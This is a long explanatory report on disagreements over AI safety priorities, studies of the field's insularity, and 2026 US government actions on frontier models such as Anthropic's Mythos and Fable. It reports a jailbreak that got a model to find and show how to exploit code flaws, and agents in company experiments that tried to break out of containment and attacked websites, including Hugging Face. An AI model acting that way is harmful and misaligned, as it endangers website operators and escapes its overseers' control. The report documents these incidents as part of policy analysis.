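As governments turned from AI safety toward security in 2025, people who feared a catastrophe from AI disagreed about where another researcher, official or lobbyist would do the most good. Some blamed the field's troubles on circles that rarely talked to outsiders.

### Four priorities

Those who put technical research first can argue that a law cannot require a safeguard nobody has invented, and that a researcher can work on one without persuading a government. Many also distrust outreach. In 2022 some writers on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, urged more people to work on slowing AI down rather than on technical research. The alignment researcher John Wentworth debated the idea with one of them, Thomas Larsen. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*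 (Segerie, 2026), the forum concluded that people would do outreach badly and it would backfire.

Others put rules and state capacity first. Reuel and colleagues warned that badly designed registration or approval requirements could fail to make AI safe while burdening researchers and shielding large companies from smaller rivals. They therefore wanted research aimed at the rules governments were already writing. Dario Amodei, whose company has drafted a federal bill, wrote in 2026 that this approach had been difficult earlier because most policymakers saw AI as another consumer app or cryptocurrency. He added that even a willing government would have struggled to design the right policies, because nobody knew exactly what form AI's effects would take.

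Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, puts advocacy first. He thinks researchers already know many useful safeguards and that companies under competitive pressure won't adopt them until governments require them to. His example is the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. The American government's AI plan mentioned screening, but the government has not made it mandatory.

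MIRI helped create the alignment field, but in 2024 its leaders concluded that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. They shifted their main effort from research to communications and policy, hoping to persuade governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has since co-written a book for the general public and spoken at a protest in San Francisco. If MIRI is right about alignment, better rules for building frontier systems would not be enough, a possibility Wei Dai had raised in 2019.

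Each priority makes sense given certain beliefs:

| Priority | How hard is alignment? | How soon is advanced AI? | What will governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Hard, but researchers can make enough progress | Late enough for research to pay off | Too little, or the wrong thing |
| Rules and state capacity | Manageable, if companies use and improve known methods | Soon enough to start now | Act sensibly if they have the staff and tools |
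| Public advocacy | Perhaps very hard, but known measures would help | Perhaps within a few years | Act once people persuade or pressure them |
| A halt | Too hard to solve in time | Possibly soon | Agree to stop if they understand the danger |

Changing one belief can change which work a person puts first. Someone who shares MIRI's view of alignment but thinks governments will never agree to stop may return to research as the only chance left. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety work, has changed his mind about two of these questions. Segerie quotes him as saying that he once expected the problem to need fundamental new insights, but now thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the risk. He has also become much more pessimistic about how many of those measures companies will adopt. One reader recalled that Shlegeris might have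 meant only AI of roughly human ability, in which case superintelligence could still require new insights.

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, has estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In his "Plan D", which roughly describes today's world, about ten people in each company try to put safeguards in place. In "Plan A", governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow development down. He first put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a cut of 84%. By July 2026 he had raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which makes the cut 58%. These are one person's judgments, but they give some support both to people who prioritize governance and to people who prioritize technical work. Political action would remove more than half the risk, and the remaining 19% would still leave a great deal of technical work to do.

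### Is political will the bottleneck?

Segerie describes persuasion as a series of levels. Policymakers first learn that serious people are worried, then come to agree with them, then push for safety, and finally do so even when it hurts them politically. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached the first level. He acknowledges a stake in the argument, since his think tank does this kind of work.

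Some of his evidence is strong. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Other figures need more care. Segerie cites a count of 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and says the number doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, going from five members to 40 would take less than a year and a half. More than three years had passed, so either most of the growth was recent or the doubling time is too short.

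The best-known figure from Jason Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, is that the United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate. In 2025, he searched organizations' websites and LinkedIn and sorted people by job title. He counted a policy analyst as a researcher and a government relations associate as an advocate, and divided the time of managers and support staff between the two. The totals were the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He left out technical alignment researchers, so the ratio describes a division within governance work.

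Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names, though he offered to show it to people with specific concerns. Researchers would still far outnumber advocates if he had counted some people differently. Counting Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers would have made the ratio 4.0 to 1, and counting all ten people at his own center as advocates would have made it 3.1 to 1.

The right ratio is harder to determine. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a crew of a thousand, but a crew of two needs both people to build. Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. The comparison works if research reaches governments mainly through advocates, but research often reaches them by other routes. Matheny and Alstott, whose testimony anticipated much of Biden's executive order, worked for a research organization,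 and government institutes use evaluators' tests directly.

Segerie's team also examined how often organizations interested in AI governance raise catastrophic risks, by searching 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them (34%), "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that a submission could discuss the danger without using those words, and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every submission. It found 108 (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar. One was from the African Union, which wrote that AI itself could be the "bad actor".

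Segerie agreed that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow. He used another Claude model to read 64 submissions that his own tool had tagged as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. About nine, or 0.6% of the total, wrote about extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. This count and the 7% figure can both be right, because an organization can worry about losing control of AI without predicting extinction. The 7% figure is more relevant to an official deciding whether to require tests for loss of control. It is not directly comparable to the 34% for "cyber", because that search also caught passing mentions.

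Segerie blames self-censorship for the small number of submissions that raised these risks. In Segerie's example, about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for international limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no risks in it because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign, though it had removed a page about risks from its own website, a removal Segerie now considers a mistake. The example is good evidence that some groups keep quiet, but many of the 1,534 submitters may not share the worry.

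Critics have also questioned Segerie's main conclusion. Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that hasty laws would lock in a bad approach, and he would want much stronger evidence before acting. Segerie attributes their disagreement mainly to different estimates of the probability of a takeover. If the chance is close to even, he argues, the harm from a flawed law is small by comparison. Another reader doubted that today's best practices would be enough. Segerie replied that incident reports and outside tests would show whether they were, and that companies would not provide this evidence unless the law required it. His argument also supports research, because someone has to design tests that can detect when those practices fail.

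### Officials who have already heard the warning

Segerie wants more conversations with officials. A year earlier, after the Paris summit, the policy writer Anton Leicht had argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the old way of briefing them no longer worked. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to hear from experts, who presented the risks along with the facts. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met several of these experts before his government set up its institute and hosted the Bletchley summit.

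By 2025, Leicht wrote, politicians knew more about AI, though less than they believed. Experts no longer looked neutral, since an aide could quickly find out which side they had taken on SB 1047, and they lacked the leverage to win an argument in ordinary politics. Voters favored safety rules when pollsters asked but cared more about other things. Republicans associated the rules with Biden, while Democrats did not campaign on them. Supporters could not quietly pass a bipartisan bill, because the measures they wanted were expensive enough for one side to make an issue of them.

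Leicht warned against relabeling the same proposals as "AI security" and expecting Republicans not to notice. He also advised against fighting for state laws, which he thought would change little and give opponents examples of bad regulation. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, so that advice now looks too cautious. But SB 53 required less of companies than SB 1047 would have, which fits Leicht's view that winning political support requires concessions.

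Leicht and Segerie disagree about how much officials know, partly because they have dealt with different ones. Leicht was writing about the countries that lead in AI, while Segerie's experience is mostly in Europe and international bodies. After a summit in Delhi, Ball said that many officials there had heard of artificial general intelligence but dismissed it as an American imperialist idea. If he is right, repeating the briefing would not help, though Segerie thinks a messenger independent of American companies might.

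Even an official who believes the warning may find it hard to act. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, imagined a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a land war in Europe, rising prices and reports of planned attacks. A worried young researcher then says that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone may die. To learn more, the official has to find time in a full week or give the subject to overworked staff, who cannot drop the issues that voters care about. Each group of experts also thinks the others are badly wrong.

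Clark then went through the official's options. Export controls anger a large industry and raise tensions abroad. A new institute needs money or people that other departments want. In negotiations over voluntary promises, the companies have more staff and better information than the government. A new law uses up much political support. If any of this prevents a catastrophe, most people will never know, and the researcher will say that it only delayed the problem. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has been on the company's side of such negotiations. His account suggests that an official can understand the danger, act in good faith and still do little.

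Time also limits what advocates can explain. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* gives Green-Lowe's estimate that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An advocate who spends that time on a complicated theory of extinction may never get to the proposed law.

### A mass movement

Some advocates would rather have voters pressure officials. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that safety advocates could never match the industry's money and influence without joining people who were already angry about jobs, surveillance, children or data centers. He argued that Congress would eventually pass something, and that the organized groups that took part would shape it.

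Leicht objected that a movement with a very broad agenda might drop catastrophic risk, because the measures that attract supporters, such as bans on new data centers, are not always good policy. He also thought a badly run campaign could damage the experts' credibility. A reader of the Transformer article worried that an alliance with the left would make AI safety a partisan issue and alienate a Republican government. Another complained that the article confused safety with governance, arguing that unemployment caused by AI is a problem for governments but does not mean that a system has escaped control.

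A professional policy advocate who replied to Segerie described a randomized experiment by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. It tested 11 possible harms on about 3,500 people to see which made them willing to act. People raised job loss most often on their own, but it was among the least effective at moving them to act. Extinction resonated least, yet reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. Advocates who want to start with everyday concerns may therefore need to choose them more carefully than McCoy's list suggests.

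Cathy Rogers of the same group told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate campaigners can use very different tactics because they agree on an overall goal. People worried about AI agree on less. MIRI wants frontier development to stop, while Anthropic wants rules under which it can continue.

### Seventeen interviews

If the people in these camps mostly talk to their own side, their disagreements may last longer than they should. *Big Picture AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2024), an early set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, found a varied group. The interviewer sought a range of opinions, backgrounds and seniority, but also chose people who were easy to reach. Everyone approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticized it.

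Seven of the 17 thought a takeover by misaligned AI was a likely route to catastrophe, and two explicitly disagreed. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the views of the other eight are unclear. When asked what might prevent a disaster, they talked most about technical solutions, a culture of safety among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability, evaluations and governance research. At least in this group, interest in alignment and governance went together.

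Respondents disagreed about the field's mistakes. Common answers included relying too much on theory, being too insular, helping the leading AI companies, calling for an unhelpful pause, and ignoring policy in the past. Two years later, a reader of Transformer replied that the complaint about theory was out of date. By then, Anthropic and Redwood had demonstrated in experiments some problems that early researchers had only predicted.

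### Safety and ethics papers

Two larger studies used publications to look for separate circles, but they compared AI safety with AI ethics rather than alignment work with governance work. AI ethics is a field that studies current harms such as bias and unfair automated decisions.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics by 20,690 authors. They mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and calculated that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

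That number makes the fields look more separate than they are. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of those 4,564 authors as "mixed" because their papers used keywords from both fields. They also shuffled the field labels at random within the same co-author network to see what chance would produce. In the real network, 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled one, so the fields are moderately more separate than chance would produce.

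Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was 52.9% in the shuffled network, so most of this concentration would exist even if the fields were thoroughly mixed. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero in both networks.

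In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined ideas from both. Of the papers they could score, 95.4% scored low on both, which they called "disengagement". Among the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without much real exchange, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 mainly attacked the other side.

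Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but a low score can't show that the disengagement is deliberate. A paper on making image recognition more reliable has no particular reason to discuss the ethics literature. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 of them by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the model was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

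Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics both want to explain how AI systems reach decisions, doubt what benchmarks measure, and consider existing governance inadequate. But of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, compared with one of the 21 from ethics.

Neither study can measure how well alignment and governance researchers work together, because governance appears on both sides of the comparison. Roytburg and Miller drew some of their ethics keywords from writing on regulation, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found governance papers in both collections. If an interpretability researcher and a lawyer wrote a paper together on auditing frontier models, either study might count it as ordinary safety research.

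Measuring that relationship would require sorting people by the work they do and including policy reports and private briefings as well as conference papers. Tracking who moves into government and which technical findings appear in rules would also help. Papers such as *Frontier AI Regulation* had authors from both groups, which shows that some of them work together but not that this is common.

### Company and academic researchers

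A third study suggests that the sharper divide may be between researchers with different employers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could do AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were in academia, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

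Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they regularly discussed the subject at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture that rewards skepticism, and one said that raising the idea risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers had watched models improve firsthand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, and the companies have investors to impress. The question had become practical a year later, when METR was assessing how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

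This matters for governance because officials often turn to professors for independent advice. Professors have less reason to promote a company, but they may know less about what its unreleased models can do. Public reporting would reduce that disadvantage, and almost all the interviewees favored transparency. They were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One explained that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less closely it matches the danger, which is also a weakness of compute thresholds.

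The sample is small and probably not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and they found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher identified the themes, and no second person checked them. The evidence about small circles also comes partly from people inside them. David Krueger, who co-wrote the study, was one of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*.

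### The insularity critique

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) gives the most detailed account of this small community. It describes how safety research moved out of universities into companies and nonprofits, where the same people often fund, hire, befriend and date one another. Coefficient Giving alone has spent more than $205 million on work related to transformative AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

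Insiders have practical reasons for working this way. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research likened to three years elsewhere. A researcher who posts on LessWrong can get detailed comments much sooner. Hiring people they already know also saves insiders the time of vetting strangers.

But outsiders then have fewer chances to find mistakes. Language researchers complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability sometimes rediscovered existing methods because they did not follow mainstream conferences. Critics of research on "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, pointed out that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers and already expected the danger. The critics took the risk seriously but wanted stronger evidence. Their point also matters to an official who receives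 the same warning from three organizations, because organizations that share a funder and many contacts may not be independent sources.

Companies also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Closer friendships between alignment and governance researchers would not get unpublished results to a regulator.

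One reader replied to Transformer that researchers often treat governance as somebody else's job without knowing whose. The reader asked researchers to work out who would have to take over where their research stops, and to write up the research so that this person could use it.

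## June to October 2026: Government testing without agreed standards

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it called too dangerous to release to the public because of its advanced hacking abilities. Two months later the American government, which had resisted AI regulation for the previous year, began deciding which models companies could release. It had no agreed standard for those decisions, and people in the field soon argued about who was to blame for that.

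### What changed the government's mind

Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI when he published *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional on June 26. He recalls that some officials and their allies had played down or mocked the risks of frontier AI. A draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 called AI's catastrophic potential a "purely speculative suspicion". These officials and allies saw state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws addressed.

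Mythos weakened their position. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it partly inspired a proposed order on AI safety that Trump backed away from. He signed a revised order on June 2. The rejected May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30.

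The order does not explain why 30 days would be enough to test a model. It also cites no test result, and refers only to "new national security considerations" that advanced AI introduces. A developer's announcement about its own product prompted the order. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that later in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defense. Officials therefore had good reasons to worry, but no published measure of how much danger was unacceptable.

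### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create two things. One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

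The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether a model it was still developing met the definition. If it did, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government would choose those partners together, including operators of critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers had access to it. The order stated that its section on the framework did not authorize a mandatory license.

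Unlike Biden's order and the European and Californian laws, this one selects models by their performance on a test rather than by the compute used to train them. It can therefore cover efficient models that fall below a compute threshold, but a developer learns the score only once it has a model to test. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be selected.

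Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, and the British and American institutes did the same with many of their cyber challenges in 2024. But they published the number of tasks, how hard each one was and how each model did. Under the new order, outside researchers may not even learn the score that makes a model "covered".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. It warned that the government could miss serious risks if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short, and that sensitive details about models and cyber threats would collect in federal systems, where hackers might look for them. The service saw the order as part of a move away from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward protecting against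 cyberattacks.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, before the tests or the framework existed, the government used a different legal power to act against a model. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version of it that the company had just released to the public. The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

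The technical evidence was a jailbreak, which apparently reached the government in a report from Amazon. According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak got the model to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw. This proved that Anthropic's safeguards could be bypassed, but it did not show how much the model would help an attacker who already had other tools, which is the marginal risk that Bommasani and his colleagues had wanted governments to measure. Programmers also look for flaws to fix them, so the same answer can help attackers or defenders.

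Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The article said the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but that Congress should create that power openly. It also cited an Axios report that officials had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, without success. One official said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. A release standard based only on a model's test score would not have addressed that concern, because the danger also depends on how well the targets can defend themselves.

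The legal basis was weak too. Export rules normally apply to listed items or to the transfer of something that already exists, not to answers a model has yet to generate. The Biden administration had planned a category covering model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review.

Politics made the decision harder to interpret. The Defense Department had been trying since February to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement over a contract for classified systems. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during this dispute. The NSA was supposed to judge models' hacking abilities, and Mythos 5 was one of the most important models to judge. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the Fable ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration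 would regulate AI.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. According to Steptoe, Anthropic promised in exchange to look for weaknesses in its own security, plan later releases with officials and tell them about people who misused its models. The department's AI laboratory tested Anthropic's new safety filter. This was a narrower job than certifying a model as safe, because the testers knew which weakness Anthropic had to repair.

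### Voluntary testing under threat

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to give everyone access. The administration approved a wider launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

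The Center for American Progress, a liberal research organization, argues that a company cannot freely refuse a request after watching the government take a competitor's model offline. Ball, who is on the other side of politics, made the same prediction when Trump signed the order. The sequence of events and Altman's evident reluctance support them, though neither can prove that OpenAI agreed because of what happened to Anthropic. The center concedes that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that presidents may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to put conditions on that power, including public disclosure and court review.

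Ball's complaint in Hyperdimensional was more practical. He believed that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to earn approval, so officials would keep refusing until somebody wrote a standard. He argued that delay is expensive because companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. But the refusals ended without a public standard. Fable was back after 19 days and OpenAI had permission within 12, though other developers could learn little from these approvals about how to get their own.

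### A secret framework and an accord

By late July the White House had sent a draft of its voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #179 Part 2*). On August 3 an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished and that companies would meet at the White House the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

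On September 29, the White House announced another executive order, this one on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. This continued the approach of the 2024 Seoul commitments, which relied on companies' promises instead of legal duties.

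The August framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covered and whether a company could still share a model with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested models alongside its American counterpart. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent, but the gaps he described are easy to confirm because the government has not released the text.

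There are good reasons to keep secret how an AI model can be used to break into computers, but much weaker reasons to keep the rules of the testing process secret. A government can withhold its test questions while telling developers what the tests cover, what result a model needs and how to appeal. Publishing these rules would help hackers little, but it would greatly help developers decide when to submit a model.

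### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the agency chooses a poor test, no qualified outsider could notice. The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although those partners get the most advanced models first.

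As a first step, Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private or university-run organizations that do long-term research for the government. The centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies that run the tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the companies whose models they assessed. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

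Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, so that a rural hospital or a power company could find out whether it qualified. The order gives NIST only a consulting role in the new process, although NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release.

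The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centers. They could still catch technical errors, which is Liu's main purpose. If their review had to fit inside the 30 days, the testers would have less time for the tests. The assessors could tell the NSA whether a benchmark measures hacking ability well, but somebody would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much.

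### Who was to blame for the missing standard

In June, people from the field argued online about why the government had nothing better to use. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI that summer, blamed the AI safety community, which he thought had failed to agree on standards for releasing models and had backed FLOP thresholds. The researcher Adrien Ecoffet asked for a blameless review of what had gone wrong. Yo Shavit, who in 2023 had proposed a way to detect secret training runs, defended the thresholds because they protected small models from regulation. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for Transformer, blamed the people who had opposed regulation.

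Achiam's first charge is largely right about the result. Companies set their own thresholds for their safety frameworks, and the British and American institutes tested models without a pass mark. No two developers had to meet the same standard before releasing a model that was good at hacking.

The safety community may not have been able to agree on a safety standard, since evaluators had no reliable way to show that a model was safe. In Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that nobody quite knows what an excellent safety standard would look like, and that companies can find out only by releasing models with cautious safeguards and watching how people use them. If he is right, a standard agreed in 2024 would probably have needed major changes by 2026. It would still have given officials a procedure to revise, which they lacked when the jailbreak report arrived.

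The charge about FLOP thresholds confuses a filter with a release standard. Many governance researchers did support thresholds, but mainly as a filter, which could not replace a release standard. Supporting thresholds did not stop anyone from working on a standard, and several people did both. Achiam has a stronger case if he means that thresholds took up too much of the field's political effort. Their flaws were public early enough for the field to change course. Hooker had set them out in July 2024, and Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that startups, universities and most Chinese companies had every reason to learn to do more with less compute.

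The new order partly supports Shavit. Its text sets no minimum for compute, cost or revenue, so even a small developer's model could qualify as a covered frontier model. The developer would have to ask the government to find out, because the qualifying score is classified. Under a compute threshold, the same developer could calculate its own compute and know that it was exempt. Transformer made a similar case in 2024, arguing that thresholds would keep the burden of regulation low.

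But this protection makes sense only while small models are much less dangerous than large ones. Ball expects capabilities that need huge computing power today, including Mythos's, to need much less within 6 to 18 months. A fixed threshold would then exempt developers whose models had the capabilities that alarmed the government in April.

Ball's account supports Hashim's explanation, even though Ball opposed many of the proposed regulations. He writes that some officials had dismissed the risks, and that CAISI, the American testing institute, had little involvement for much of the crisis. A new director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic lost the job within days. Other staff were reportedly ordered to stop work and not to communicate with other agencies. Ball knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. These political decisions kept some of the government's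 best-qualified people from working on the problem.

Neither Biden's order nor SB 53 contained a release standard. The vetoed SB 1047 would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but it left developers and courts to work out what counted as unreasonable. Laws of this kind would have given officials more practice and information, but not the science needed to set a release standard.

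Some people blamed poor communication. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking, who told Axios that Anthropic had done a poor job of talking to the administration and appreciating the ideological differences: "it's like they just speak different languages." Better relations might have produced a quieter agreement over Fable. But researchers had been warning officials about AI and cyberattacks for years, and Ball says he raised such concerns while he worked in the White House. Some who heard the warnings did not believe them or had other priorities.

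The investor Marc Andreessen instead blamed the government's intervention on those who had warned about AI. Ball disagrees, arguing that the administration was responding to what the models could now do, and that early warnings had been meant to prevent this kind of overreaction.

### Incidents before release

While officials worked on rules for releasing models, the models caused security incidents during companies' own experiments. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) write in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that OpenAI left the agents behind the Hugging Face attack unmonitored, with plenty of time and compute to keep trying to break out. Other experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. A September news report said the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

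Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found that AI agents had edited its practice pages, tried to use its tools to fetch content from other sites, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its database. The programmer Willison (2026) guessed that most of this came from agents being trained to do research tasks, perhaps the same ones that had defaced a German wiki in May. It would be hard for an outsider to confirm this, because a website's operator can see strange traffic but usually cannot tell which company's training run produced it.

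MacCarthy and Beier point out that these incidents happened before the companies released the models. Most rules had concentrated on release, and even a perfect release test would not have contained agents that escaped during testing. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer offers access shortly before other partners receive the model, when it may already have spent months in training and testing. SB 53 does call for large developers to summarize the risks from their internal use of models, but California decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet its threshold for an incident report.

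MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based rules for AI experiments. They believe existing controls might have contained OpenAI's agents, so a law requiring companies to use those controls could come quickly. A harder problem is that every sandbox has weaknesses, and a sufficiently capable model might escape from even the best one anyone can build. A regulator would then have to choose between allowing an experiment without reliable containment and delaying it until researchers had something better.

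Congress's quickest response would miss this problem as written. In July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers. Mowshowitz supported the bill but noted that its coverage depended on the revenue a model had already earned, so every new model would start out exempt. A model still in testing has earned nothing, so it would also be exempt unless legislators changed the wording.

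### Who would write the standards

By autumn the leading companies wanted some kind of outside check. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that regulates brokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test one another's models.

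An industry body could give developers a shared release standard, which Achiam had said was missing. It could also pay engineers more than a government agency can. But the companies might write rules they already met, or rules that a smaller competitor could not afford to follow. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wanted measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the people affected, and a duty to fix the problems.

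Ball's proposal in Hyperdimensional would make testers more independent of companies. Private auditors, licensed by the government, would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. The government could make certification mandatory, or reward certified companies with protection from some lawsuits. Ball would regulate the company as a whole because a model may change from week to week and a developer may use its most powerful models only internally. Auditors could then also examine experiments like OpenAI's. Ball admits that auditors would at first check companies against the companies' own rules, but expects the auditors to learn enough to write better ones.

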